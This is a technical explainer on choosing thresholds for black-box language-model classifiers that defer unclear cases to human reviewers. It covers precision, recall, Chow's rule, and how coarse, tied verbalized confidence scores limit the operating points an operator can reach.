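# Controlling precision and recall in black-box classifiers that defer to human reviewers when scores are coarse

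## How a threshold decides which cases reach a human reviewer

A classifier sorts cases into classes, for example by whether a post breaks a platform's rules or whether a medical report describes a disorder. Organisations increasingly use large language models for this, partly because a written instruction can replace most of the labelled examples that older classifiers needed. In the usual design, the model gives each case a number, called the *score*, and the system compares it with a cut-off, called the *threshold*, to determine whether the score is clear enough for the system to act by itself. If it is not, the system passes the case to a larger model or to a person, which is called *deferral*.

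Many operators can reach the model only through a provider's interface. *Enabling Fine-Grained Operating Points for Black-Box LLMs* (Beyazit, Navaneet and colleagues, 2025) studies the strict version, in which the interface returns only text. The operator of such a *black-box classifier* cannot retrain the model or see its weights or internal probabilities, but can still adjust the instruction, the number of calls and the threshold.

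Content moderation is a large-scale example. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy more advanced AI systems to enforce its content rules over the next few years. In June, The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that the company aimed to have AI handle more than 90% of the review workload for some content formats by the end of the year. How such systems should divide the work with people is still an open question. In October, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, asked the public for views on routing content and escalating it to human review in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026).

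Deferral often runs through several stages. Pereira (2026) reports in *SafeChat* that the delivery company DoorDash uses fast internal models to filter out the obvious chat messages and a language model to score the nuanced ones. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes a further division in which the language model decides easy cases quickly, while human experts get the cases that depend on cultural context or ambiguous intent, along with the model's reasons.

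### Counting the errors

Take a platform that receives 100,000 posts a day, of which 1% break its rules. The rule-breaking posts are the *positive* class and all others the *negative* class. The score $s$ is the estimated probability that a post is positive, and the system flags every post whose score is at or above the threshold. Suppose that at the current threshold it catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless posts. A *confusion matrix* sets out the four possible outcomes:

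| | Breaks the rules | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 true positives (TP) | 4,950 false positives (FP) |
| Not flagged | 100 false negatives (FN) | 94,050 true negatives (TN) |

Three ratios summarise the table. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, *recall* the share of truly positive cases that the system flags, and the *false positive rate* the share of truly negative cases that it flags:

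$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad \text{false positive rate}=\frac{FP}{FP+TN}.$$

At the assumed recall of 90% and false positive rate of 5%, the classifier flags 5,850 posts a day, of which 900 are violations, so precision is about 15%. If every flagged post goes to a reviewer, the platform needs 5,850 reviews a day, or 6.5 for each violation found. Deleting flagged posts automatically would also delete 4,950 harmless posts a day.

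Precision is this low because violations are rare. With prevalence $\pi$ (the share of positives among all cases), recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$,

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}.$$

At 10% prevalence, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of 67%. At 1%, an operator who wants 95% precision without losing recall can allow only 47 false positives among 99,000 harmless posts, a false positive rate of about 0.05%. This is roughly a hundredth of the rate assumed. Precision measured on a test set that is half violations therefore does little to predict precision on the platform.

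Two further measures describe the division of labour. *Coverage* is the share of cases that the system decides automatically, and *risk* is the error rate among those:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{automatic decisions}}{\text{all cases}},\qquad \text{risk}=\frac{\text{wrong automatic decisions}}{\text{automatic decisions}}.$$

If reviewers see all flagged posts and the rest stay up, coverage is 94,150 out of 100,000, and risk is 100 / 94,150, about 0.1%. Although this risk is low, one violation in ten stays online. When positives are rare, risk and recall can give very different impressions of the same system, so an operator has to know which of them a target refers to.

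Each setting of the system yields one pair of precision and recall values, called an *operating point*. Raising the flagging threshold never increases the number of flags, and it usually improves precision but lowers recall.

### Where the threshold sits

The simplest deployed systems use one threshold to flag cases for review. *PinSieve* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Pinterest, where light models handle the easy items and a model that uses both images and text scores the rest for low quality. Items below the threshold pass automatically, and reviewers receive everything at or above it. The operators choose the threshold to meet a target for the false negative rate, which is one minus recall. The new system automatically passed 42% of the difficult items, compared with 20% for its predecessor, at a slightly lower estimated false negative rate. Pinterest estimates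 this rate from audit samples because nobody routinely checks passed items.

With a flagging threshold, the classifier can clear a case on its own but can't make a final positive decision. Other systems let it do both and apply the threshold to the model's confidence in its own label. Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, formalise this accept-or-defer rule. The predicted label is positive if $s\ge 0.5$ and negative otherwise, and the confidence in that label is $q=\max(s,1-s)$. The system accepts the label when $q$ reaches the threshold and defers to a human reviewer otherwise. Posts with scores of 0.04 and 0.96 both have a confidence of 0.96, so the system either accepts both labels or defers both posts. If it accepts the labels, the first post stays up and the second comes down. Strong, Men and Noble (2024), in *Trustworthy and Practical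 AI for Healthcare*, apply an equivalent rule to medical reports, deferring those whose probability of a disorder is closest to 0.5.

The same idea works with more than two classes if the system compares the probability of the most likely class with the threshold. For example, *Sem-Detect* (2026) is a detector that sorts peer reviews into human-written, AI-generated and AI-refined. With a threshold of 0.80, it classified 79% of the reviews automatically, with 94.7% accuracy on those, so its coverage was 79% and its risk was 5.3%.

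*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) uses two thresholds. Cases that score below the lower threshold $\tau_l$ become automatic negatives, cases at or above the upper threshold $\tau_u$ become automatic positives, and cases in the band between them go to human reviewers. If each score $s$ is an accurate probability that the case is positive, the operator can forecast the results before review starts. The expected number of false positives is the sum of $1-s$ over the automatic positives, the expected number of false negatives is the sum of $s$ over the automatic negatives, and the review load is the number of cases in the band.

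The band is the most general of these designs. A band placed symmetrically around 0.5, such as 0.2 to 0.8, gives the same results as the accept-or-defer rule, except for cases exactly on an edge. If the upper threshold is above 1, no case is automatically positive, and the band becomes Pinterest's flagging rule.

### What operators aim for

Operators choose thresholds to satisfy some target, and the target usually takes one of three forms.

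An operator may choose the threshold by first setting a constraint on an error measure, such as a precision of at least 95%. Beyazit and colleagues give the example of a bank that blocks suspicious transactions, which needs both high recall and a low false positive rate to avoid annoying honest customers. Among the thresholds that satisfy the constraint, the operator then picks the one that does best on another measure, such as recall or coverage.

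Review capacity may set the threshold. A moderation team that can handle 500 reviews a day would sort the 100,000 posts by score and flag the top 500. Because there are 1,000 violations, recall then cannot exceed 50%, however good the scores. Muric and Minton show that if the system can also decide high-scoring and low-scoring cases alone, reviewing the cases nearest 0.5 improves accuracy most, since reviewing a case with probability $s$ prevents an expected $\min(s,1-s)$ errors. This does not hold for every objective. For F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, the best single cut-off is generally below 0.5, and the most useful review band may shift accordingly.

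The last form is a price on each error and each review, and here the thresholds follow from a short derivation. Let a wrong automatic decision cost $C$ and a review cost $R$, and assume that reviewers are always right (real ones are not, and a later section takes up what that changes). Removing a post with score $s$ has an expected cost of $(1-s)C$, because the post is harmless with probability $1-s$. Leaving it up has an expected cost of $sC$. The cheaper of the two costs $(1-q)C$. The system should therefore act automatically when

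$$(1-q)\,C<R,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad q>1-\frac{R}{C}.$$

This is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow. The ratio $c=R/C$ is the cost of a review relative to that of an error. The system removes the post if $s>1-c$, leaves it up if $s<c$, and defers in between. If a review costs one dollar and an error five, then $c=0.2$ and the system defers between 0.2 and 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule doesn't require exact probabilities for clear cases, since any probability above 0.8, whether 0.88 or 0.96, leads to the same decision.

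Reviews are worthwhile only if $c$, the cost of a review relative to that of an error, is below 0.5, because the more likely of two labels is wrong at most half the time. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) estimates both costs for a real moderation workflow, using reviewers' hourly rate for the cost of a review and the expected loss from customers who leave for the cost of an error. The resulting ratio is about 0.64, which would mean no reviews in the simple two-label case. The system still sends cases to reviewers because it applies its threshold to a separate model's estimate of the probability that the language model's answer is correct, and that estimate can fall below one half.

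Different errors usually have different costs. If a wrongful removal costs $A$ and a missed violation costs $B$, the same comparison gives an upper threshold of $1-R/A$ and a lower one of $R/B$, as long as the lower threshold is below the upper. If a review costs one dollar, a wrongful removal four and a missed violation ten, the platform should remove above 0.75, leave up below 0.10 and review the rest. In *Toward Auditable and Calibrated AI for Dementia-Related Crash Severity Prediction*, Chhetri, Baitullah and Das (2026) assign unequal penalties to errors in sorting road-crash records, with 5 units for mistaking a fatal or severe crash for one without injury and 2 for the reverse. They chose these numbers themselves to express priorities, and most operators would probably have to do the same.

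Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, considered two of the three forms of target, minimising expected cost and minimising errors at a given rejection rate. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that minimising cost, maximising coverage under a limit on risk, and minimising risk at a required coverage all lead to the same kind of strategy. The system accepts cases whose expected error is below a cut-off, defers those above it, and may have to accept cases exactly at the cut-off with a certain probability. This random choice is never needed for a cost target, but it matters for the other two when many cases share exactly the same value. Such ties are rare with continuous scores but common with the scores that language models write, as the next section explains.

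### Where the score comes from

The most direct way to get a score from a language model is to ask for one. *Verbalized confidence* is a confidence number that the model writes out as text, such as "95%". It works through any interface, but the number needs care, since it often refers to the answer the model gave and not to the positive class. A "no" with 95% confidence and a "yes" with 95% confidence carry the same number and mean opposite things. If an operator flagged every post with a stated confidence of 0.9 or more, the posts that the model most firmly judged harmless would land in the review queue. Sun and colleagues therefore convert a stated confidence $c$ (a different quantity from the cost ratio above) into a class probability first:

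$$s=\begin{cases}c & \text{if the answer is yes}\\ 1-c & \text{if the answer is no.}\end{cases}$$

A "no" at 95% confidence becomes 0.05, and a "yes" at 55% stays at 0.55. You can also prompt the model for the probability of the positive class, as Strong and colleagues do, and then no conversion is necessary.

A language model writes text in small units called tokens, and before each one it computes a probability for every token that could come next. If the instruction requires a yes or a no, these *token probabilities* give a score, $s=P(\text{yes})/(P(\text{yes})+P(\text{no}))$, which is the formula Pinterest's system uses. Some providers return the logarithms of the probabilities, called logprobs, alongside the text. Bachar and colleagues call this "gray-box" access, between black-box access and full access to the model's internals.

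### Three properties of a score

*Ranking quality* is how well a score puts positives above negatives or, when the system thresholds its confidence in a label, correct answers above wrong ones. It depends only on the order of the scores, so an operator with a fixed capacity of 500 reviews would flag the same posts if every score were halved.

*Calibration* is agreement between the stated probability and the observed frequency. If scores are calibrated, 80% of posts with a score of 0.8 are violations. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups cases into bins by score and averages the gap between mean score and actual share of positives, weighting each bin by its size. Strong and colleagues warn that when positives are rare, the low-score bins hold most of the cases, so they dominate the average and can hide large errors at higher scores. Chow's rule depends on calibration because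 it compares probabilities directly with costs. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) therefore calls the rule inappropriate when the scores are inexact estimates from data. Recalibration can correct much of this error. Chhetri and colleagues used it to cut the calibration error from 0.089 to 0.033 without changing any predicted class.

*Resolution* is how many well-spread operating points a score offers. Neither of the other properties guarantees it, since a score could rank cases well and match the observed frequencies while taking only four different values. As Sun and colleagues point out, an operator who wants to automate the most confident 70% of cases might then find that no threshold selects 70%. Ordinary recalibration does not help, because it maps equal scores to equal scores.

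## Why tied scores leave only a few reachable operating points

A threshold compares every score with the same number, so cases with equal scores always get the same decision. Cases that share a score form a *tied group*, which a threshold cannot split.

Suppose an operator lowers the flagging threshold slowly from 1. Nothing happens until it reaches the highest score in the data, and then the system flags every case with that score at once. Nothing more happens until the threshold reaches the next score down. The flagged set at threshold $t$ is

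$$F(t)=\{x : s(x)\ge t\},$$

and it changes only when $t$ passes a value that some case actually has. If the scores take $V$ distinct values, there are exactly $V$ non-empty flagged sets. The system therefore has at most $V$ operating points, leaving aside the trivial one where it flags nothing. Sun and colleagues give the same bound for the accept-or-defer rule. For flagging, the useful number is really $V-1$, which is how *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor* (2019) counts thresholds, because flagging every case isn't much of a choice either.

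The bound holds for any fixed rule that uses no randomness, however well the score ranks items. A later section covers breaking ties at random.

### An example with six groups

In this example, a model gives only six different scores to 10,000 cases, 500 of which are positive. Each row of the table shows the result of lowering the threshold to the next score.

| Threshold | Cases added | Positives among them | Total flagged | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
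|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 100 | 98 | 100 | 98.0% | 19.6% | 0.02% |
| 0.95 | 300 | 240 | 400 | 84.5% | 67.6% | 0.65% |
| 0.90 | 200 | 80 | 600 | 69.7% | 83.6% | 1.9% |
| 0.70 | 400 | 40 | 1,000 | 45.8% | 91.6% | 5.7% |
| 0.30 | 1,500 | 30 | 2,500 | 19.5% | 97.6% | 21.2% |
| 0.05 | 7,500 | 12 | 10,000 | 5.0% | 100% | 100% |

These six operating points are the only reachable ones, even though the score ranks cases well. If you draw one positive and one negative case at random, the positive has the higher score about 97% of the time, counting a tie as half.

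Suppose the operator requires a precision of at least 90%. The threshold of 0.98 gives 98%, and the next threshold down gives 84.5%, which is too low. The operator has to stay at 0.98 and finds only 98 of the 500 positives, a recall of 19.6%. Precision is eight points higher than required, but no threshold gives more recall while keeping precision at or above 90%.

A recall target of 95% means finding 475 positives. At 0.70 the system finds 458, 17 too few, and the next group adds 1,500 cases. Meeting the target therefore takes 2,500 reviews and brings recall to 97.6%. The last 1,500 reviews find 30 positives, or one in 50, compared with one in ten in the previous group.

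A team that can review 500 cases has a similar problem, because the available thresholds send it either 400 cases or 600. With 400, a fifth of its capacity goes unused. With 600, the team would probably review cases until the day ends, so which 100 it skips would depend on the order of arrival, which is unrelated to the score.

Ties do no harm when each group of tied scores contains only positives or only negatives. If every positive scored 0.9 and every negative 0.1, one threshold would give perfect precision and recall. The ties in the example do harm because they mix the two classes within groups, such as the 80 positives and 120 negatives at 0.90.

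### Repairs that leave the groups intact

Setting the threshold in finer steps, such as 0.001 instead of 0.05, cannot separate cases with tied scores. Thresholds of 0.901, 0.92 and 0.949 all flag the same 400 cases because no case scores between them. Sun and colleagues state that the number of reachable operating points is at most $\min(V,K)$, where $V$ is the number of distinct scores and $K$ is the number of thresholds on offer. With six scores, 200 thresholds give no more operating points than six well-placed ones.

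Recalibration can't split a group either, though the scores in the example are poorly calibrated. Only 40% of the cases at 0.90 are positive, and only 10% of those at 0.70. The *Probability calibration* guide for scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning, describes two standard methods. One of them, *sigmoid calibration*, passes every score through an S-shaped curve. The curve is strictly monotone, so it moves the groups along the scale without merging or reordering them. An ideal recalibration would turn the six scores into 0.98, 0.80, 0.40, 0.10, 0.02 and 0.0016. The thresholds would change, but the precision and recall columns of the table would stay the same.

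*Isotonic regression*, the other method, fits a step function that never decreases. The scikit-learn guide notes that it introduces ties, which can make the problem worse. The usual algorithm pools neighbouring groups whose observed frequencies are in the wrong order. Suppose that 200 of the 400 cases at 0.70 had been positive, a higher share than at 0.90. The algorithm would merge the two groups into 600 cases with a common score of 0.467, and the system would lose an operating point. *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves* (Pic, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the algorithm changes nothing if the share of positives already rises with the score, as it does in the example. With a small labelled sample, though, two groups can easily appear in the wrong order by chance.

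Calibration can still matter a great deal when errors and reviews have a price, even if resolution stays the same. At the earlier prices of one dollar per review and five per error, and with reviewers who are always right, Chow's rule defers cases with scores between 0.2 and 0.8. With the raw scores, the rule automatically labels the top three groups positive, with 182 errors, sends 1,900 cases to review, and misses 12 positives among the lowest scores. The total is 2,870 dollars. With the recalibrated scores, it sends only the 500 cases that originally scored 0.95 or 0.90 to review and decides the rest automatically, with 84 errors, for a total of 920 dollars.

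Calibration helps here because a cost target requires only one decision per group. The system assigns the same risk to every member of a tied group, so the same decision minimizes cost for all of them. Meeting a target for precision, recall or workload exactly may instead require splitting a group.

### How the accept-or-defer rule folds scores together

The accept-or-defer rule thresholds the confidence $q=\max(s,1-s)$, so it can tie inputs whose scores differ, such as 0.1 and 0.9. In one case that Sun and colleagues measured, four different class probabilities produced two acceptance levels for this reason.

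In the example, 0.95 and 0.05 both become 0.95, and 0.70 and 0.30 both become 0.70. The six scores shrink to four acceptance levels:

| Accept if confidence is at least | Coverage | Wrong automatic decisions | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 1% | 2 | 2.0% |
| 0.95 | 79% | 74 | 0.94% |
| 0.90 | 81% | 194 | 2.4% |
| 0.70 | 100% | 584 | 5.8% |

Coverage jumps from 1% to 79% in a single step because the 300 cases at 0.95 and the 7,500 at 0.05 are now automated together. Automatic positives at 0.95 are wrong 20% of the time, but automatic negatives at 0.05 are wrong only 0.16% of the time. No threshold keeps risk below 0.5%, even though three quarters of all cases are almost free of errors.

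Two separate thresholds, as in Muric and Minton's review band, avoid the problem. The system can automatically label cases at or above 0.98 positive and cases below 0.10 negative, and send the 2,400 in between to reviewers. Coverage is then 76% with 14 errors, a risk of 0.18%. If the predicted label still changes at 0.5, the upper threshold has five distinct positions and the lower one has three. That gives 15 combinations, compared with five settings for the folded rule, including the one that defers everything.

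Recalibration can undo some of the folding if it treats the two halves of the scale differently. The ideal recalibration above turns scores of 0.95 and 0.05 into 0.80 and 0.0016, whose confidences are 0.80 and 0.998, so the two groups separate again. But it also gives the groups that originally scored 0.98 and 0.30 the same confidence, 0.98. *Temperature scaling*, a common method that divides the log-odds of every score by one constant, is symmetric around 0.5, so it can't undo any folding.

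### Measures of resolution

The simplest measure is $G_q$, which Sun and colleagues define as the number of distinct values of $q$ in the test data after rounding to four decimals. In the example, $G_q=4$, while a flagging rule thresholds $s$ directly, which takes six distinct values.

A count can mislead when nearly all cases share one value. Sun and colleagues therefore add an entropy. They divide the range of $q$ from 0.5 to 1 into 20 equal bins, write $p_b$ for the share of cases in bin $b$, and compute

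$$H_q=-\sum_{b=1}^{20}p_b\log p_b .$$

With the natural logarithm, $H_q$ is 0 if all cases fall into one bin and about 3.0 if they spread evenly over all 20. The four levels in the example hold 1%, 78%, 2% and 19% of the cases, each in its own bin, so $H_q\approx 0.63$. By this measure, they spread the cases slightly less than two equally common levels would, which have an entropy of 0.69.

You can also look at the share of cases in the largest tied group, which is 75% for $s$ and, because of the folding, 78% for $q$. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) use a related measure, the share of cases that have one of the five most common values. That share is 99% for $s$ in the example and necessarily 100% for $q$.

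These measures describe how the cases spread over the scores. An operator cares more about how the operating points spread over precision or recall, and the two can differ widely. The group at 0.95 contains only 3% of the cases but 48% of the positives, so it barely affects the entropy but leaves a 48-point gap in the recall column.

Beyazit and colleagues measure the operating points themselves. Their *operational granularity* lays a uniform grid over one axis, such as recall from 0 to 1, and looks for the finest grid in which every cell contains at least one operating point:

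$$g=\min\Big\{w>0 : \text{each cell } [mw,(m+1)w),\ m=0,\dots,\lceil 1/w\rceil-1,\ \text{contains a point}\Big\}.$$

Smaller values mean finer control. In the example, the recall values are 0.196, 0.676, 0.836, 0.916, 0.976 and 1. A cell width of 0.3 fails because no point lies between 0.3 and 0.6. Every width up to 0.338 fails in some such way. Just above 0.338, three cells cover the axis, with 0.196 in the first, 0.676 in the second and the remaining values in the third, so the granularity of recall is about 0.34. The same procedure gives 0.17 for precision and 0.50 for the false positive rate. (The ROC formula in the paper has $FP+TP$ in the denominator of the false positive rate, evidently a misprint for $FP+TN$.)

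Every cell needs its own point, so $V$ distinct scores cannot bring the granularity below $1/V$. But having many distinct scores does not guarantee fine granularity, and Beyazit and colleagues warn that the scores may crowd into one region and leave the rest of the axis empty. Suppose the model in the example had given the cases at the bottom 7,500 different scores between 0 and 0.05. The number of distinct scores would rise from 6 to 7,505, and the largest tied group would shrink from 75% of the cases to 15%. Granularity would improve from 0.50 to 0.11 for the false positive rate but stay at 0.34 for recall, and an operator who needs 90% precision would still be limited to a recall of 19.6%.

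Beyazit and colleagues describe the measure as the smallest adjustment that an operator can always make, but the adjustment needed can be somewhat larger, because a gap can stretch across most of two neighbouring cells. The step from 19.6% to 67.6% recall is 48 points wide, not 34. The largest gap between neighbouring points would be a clearer statistic. Both statistics also count gaps where nobody would want to operate. The value of 0.50 for the false positive rate comes entirely from the empty stretch between 21% and 100%, whereas four of the six points lie below 6%.

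Some precision values may also be impossible for any classifier to achieve at a given recall, as *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation* (2012) shows. With 100 positives and 200 negatives, a precision of 20% at a recall of 60% would require 240 false positives, which is more than the number of negatives. The impossible combinations depend on prevalence, so granularity values for precision are hard to compare between datasets.

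For a particular deployment, I would therefore trust a table of the reachable points over any of these summaries.

### How straight lines hide the gaps

Researchers usually compare scoring methods by the area under a curve, which they draw by joining separate points. How they join the points hardly matters when the scores take thousands of distinct values, but it can change which method ranks highest when there are only six.

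Merdjanovska and colleagues demonstrated this with five ways of getting confidence scores from the language model Qwen3-32B, averaging the results over four classification datasets. They plotted accuracy on the accepted cases against the share of cases rejected (one minus coverage) and measured the area under the curve. *Consistency sampling* asks for the class four times and uses the share of answers that match the most common one. The two verbalized methods ask for a written confidence, either for one answer or for each of the two best guesses. *Verbalization sampling* averages written confidences over four answers. The last method uses the token probability of the class label.

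| Method | Area with straight lines (rank) | Area with steps (rank) | Cases in the five most common values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency sampling | 0.808 (1) | 0.683 (5) | 100% |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.758 (2) | 0.713 (4) | 92% |
| Verbalized, two guesses | 0.757 (3) | 0.731 (2) | 93% |
| Verbalization sampling | 0.741 (4) | 0.734 (1) | 45% |
| Token probability | 0.723 (5) | 0.723 (3) | 0% |

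Both columns of areas use the same model answers and confidences. They differ only in how the points are joined, and this moves consistency sampling from first place to last. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for which the researchers had no token probabilities, consistency sampling also fell from first to last, out of four methods.

Part of the reason is that, by convention, these curves end at an accuracy of 1, where the system rejects everything. If the score is coarse, the last real operating point may be far from that end, and a straight line between the two adds a long stretch of rising accuracy that no threshold can achieve. In an extreme case, a model would report the same confidence for every answer, which is as uninformative as reporting random confidences. Random confidences gave an area of 0.652 in the Qwen experiment, which should be close to the model's accuracy when it rejects nothing.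 With a constant confidence, a straight line from 0.652 to 1 would give an area of about 0.83, more than any of the five real methods, while steps would give 0.652.

A step curve holds accuracy at the level of the last reachable point until the next one begins, which matches what an operator with a fixed threshold gets. On a set of film reviews, Qwen's verbalized confidence allowed the system to reject either 23.6% of the cases for an accuracy of 97.9% or 39.7% for 98.7%, with no options in between. An operator who needs 98% accuracy therefore has to reject 39.7% of the cases, whereas interpolating linearly between the two points would give about 26%.

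Merdjanovska and colleagues reviewed published code and found that researchers commonly join the points on this curve with straight lines. They suspect this is because the scikit-learn library has dedicated functions for the areas under better-known curves but none for the area under this one, so researchers use its general-purpose area function, which joins points this way.

Straight lines between operating points are valid on an *ROC curve*, which plots recall against the false positive rate. A system can reach any point on the line between two thresholds by choosing between them at random for each case, with a set probability. Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, explain why this fails when precision is on one of the axes. The denominators of recall and the false positive rate are the numbers of positives and negatives, which stay fixed,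 so both rates change linearly with that probability. Precision's denominator is the number of flagged cases, which changes along with the numerator.

To find the true path between points $A$ and $B$, Davis and Goadrich interpolate the counts. If the system gains $x$ true positives beyond $A$, it gains $kx$ false positives on average, where

$$k=\frac{FP_B-FP_A}{TP_B-TP_A},\qquad \text{precision}(x)=\frac{TP_A+x}{TP_A+FP_A+(1+k)x}.$$

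Between the thresholds of 0.98 and 0.95 in the example, the system gains 240 true positives and 60 false ones, so $k=0.25$. Precision reaches 90% at $x=64$, when the system flags 180 cases and 162 of them are positive. A coin could therefore raise recall from 19.6% to 32.4% on average, with precision at 90%. At a recall of 48%, precision with the coin would be only 86.5%, whereas a straight line between the two points on the precision-recall plot gives 90%.

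In the example, the area under the whole curve is 0.76 with steps, 0.80 with correct interpolation and 0.82 with straight lines. Straight lines overstate the area more when points are far apart and positives are rare. In a case from Davis and Goadrich with 433 positives, 56,164 negatives and a single operating point at 2% recall and 100% precision, correct interpolation gives an area of 0.031 and straight lines give 0.50. The documentation for scikit-learn's *average_precision_score*, which uses steps, also warns that straight lines can give overly optimistic results.

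Some evaluations have to order tied cases. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) retains a fixed share of the cases and breaks ties by their order in the input. This nominally reaches every target coverage, including those that no threshold on the score could select. It can also distort the error rates if the input order is related to the labels.

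*Role Support in Knowledge-Graph Error Ranking* (2025), whose coverage score takes only three values, warns against an even more flattering order, in which correct answers come first within each tie. Consider a coverage of 50% under the accept-or-defer rule in the example. The system accepts the 100 cases at a confidence of 0.98, with 2 errors, and needs another 4,900 from the 7,800 cases at 0.95, which contain 72 errors. With correct answers first, all 4,900 are right and the risk is 0.04%. The paper instead averages over all possible choices within the tied group, which gives an expected risk of

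$$\frac{2+4{,}900\times 72/7{,}800}{5{,}000}\approx 0.94\%.$$

Chen, Miao and colleagues (2024) show how much such choices matter in practice in *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values*. They gave ten software tools the output of one classifier that separated a target type of blood cell from everything else. The classifier gave only yes-or-no predictions, so it had a single non-trivial operating point. The tools returned six different values for the area under the precision-recall curve, from 0.416 to 0.684.

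## How coarse the scores of language models are, and why

Real models produce about as few distinct scores as the six-score example. The number depends partly on whether the model is prompted for a class probability or for its confidence in its own answer.

### Counts on classification tasks

Beyazit and colleagues pooled about 42,000 cases from 11 binary classification datasets, on subjects from sentiment to heart disease, and asked three models to write a probability for each class. For one model, they also read the token probability of a yes-or-no decision. The last three columns give the operational granularity defined earlier, where smaller values mean finer control.

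| Score | Distinct values | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.0 Sonnet, written | 16 | 0.080 | 0.450 | 0.191 |
| Nova Pro 1.0, written | 23 | 0.085 | 0.424 | 0.270 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, written | 21 | 0.128 | 0.219 | 0.194 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, token probability | 41,671 | 0.001 | 0.028 | 0.028 |

The token probability gave almost every case its own score, while no model wrote more than 23 different values. Claude's granularity of 0.45 for recall means that its scores have a gap of about 45 percentage points of recall with no operating point. Collecting more data doesn't help much, because the number of distinct values grew more slowly than the number of cases.

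Sun and colleagues tested nine models on general yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), on whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), and on biomedical questions (PubMedQA). They counted acceptance levels (distinct values of $q$ after folding) on test sets of roughly 300 cases. They left out two combinations because the models' output was too often malformed.

| Model | BoolQ | MNLI | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
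| GPT-5-nano | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | – | 7 | 7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7 | 2 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | – | 3 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6 | 5 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8 | 6 | 9 |

The median over the 25 combinations is six levels, and in the median combination 58% of the cases share one level. With GPT-5-nano, the threshold can only switch automation on or off. GPT-4o-mini has 2 levels on one task and 11 on another, so the number of levels on a published benchmark is a poor guide to the number on a new task. Larger test sets would probably reveal a few more levels, but these would be rare and affect few cases.

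Merdjanovska and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B for its confidence in the label it had chosen. On 872 film reviews, the model used only eight values (0.60, 0.65, 0.70, 0.75, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.98) and gave more than half of the reviews 0.95. It used no more than 12 values on any of their four datasets. Letting the model reason before it answered made little difference. The five most common values covered 89% of cases with reasoning and 92% without. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the shares were 90% and 96%.

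### Newer models

In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) give the most detailed counts for newer models. They asked six models to answer 1,000 multiple-choice knowledge questions, 1,319 mathematics problems and 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and to give a whole-number confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer.

| Model | Most common value | Share of the top three values | Distinct values used |
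|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 (42.1%) | 85.3% | 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 (68.4%) | 92.1% | 17 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 (35.6%) | 78.2% | 28 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 (38.9%) | 81.5% | 24 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 (51.2%) | 88.6% | 19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 (55.8%) | 90.3% | 15 |

These numbers measure confidence in an answer rather than class probability, since the questions have no positive class, but the table still applies to deferral. An operator who thresholds Gemini's confidence has to automate at least 68.4% of the answers or none. Gemini was right on 79% of the answers it gave a confidence of 100, so even the strictest threshold leaves a risk of 21%.

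I would not rely on the finer details of this study. Gemini's accuracy over all answers was 78%, so the large group of answers with a score of 100 was hardly more accurate than the rest. If all answers were pooled, a right answer could then outrank a wrong one at most 57% of the time, counting ties as half. Dai and Wang report 79%. Averaging over three very different datasets might explain the gap, but they don't discuss it.

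Other researchers have found the same crowding at the top of the scale. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) tested seven small open models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek families on 524 trivia questions. On average, the models stated at least 95% confidence in 91.7% of the trials that gave a readable number, and two of them never stated less than 50%. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) sampled ten answers per mathematics question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. Fewer than 5% of the stated confidences were below 0.5, and wrong answers also got high values.

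There is less evidence for still newer models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-sol gave almost all its answers a confidence between 90 and 100, while Claude Fable 5 used more of the scale. The paper groups confidences into ranges, so it doesn't show how many thresholds either model's scores would allow.

### Round numbers as a learned habit

Beyazit and colleagues examined the written probabilities digit by digit. Over the 11 datasets, the first decimal took all ten digits, with the extremes slightly more common, but the second was usually 0 or 5 in all three models. If the first decimal can be any digit and the second only 0 or 5, there are 21 possible values from 0 to 1, which is close to the 16, 21 and 23 values they counted.

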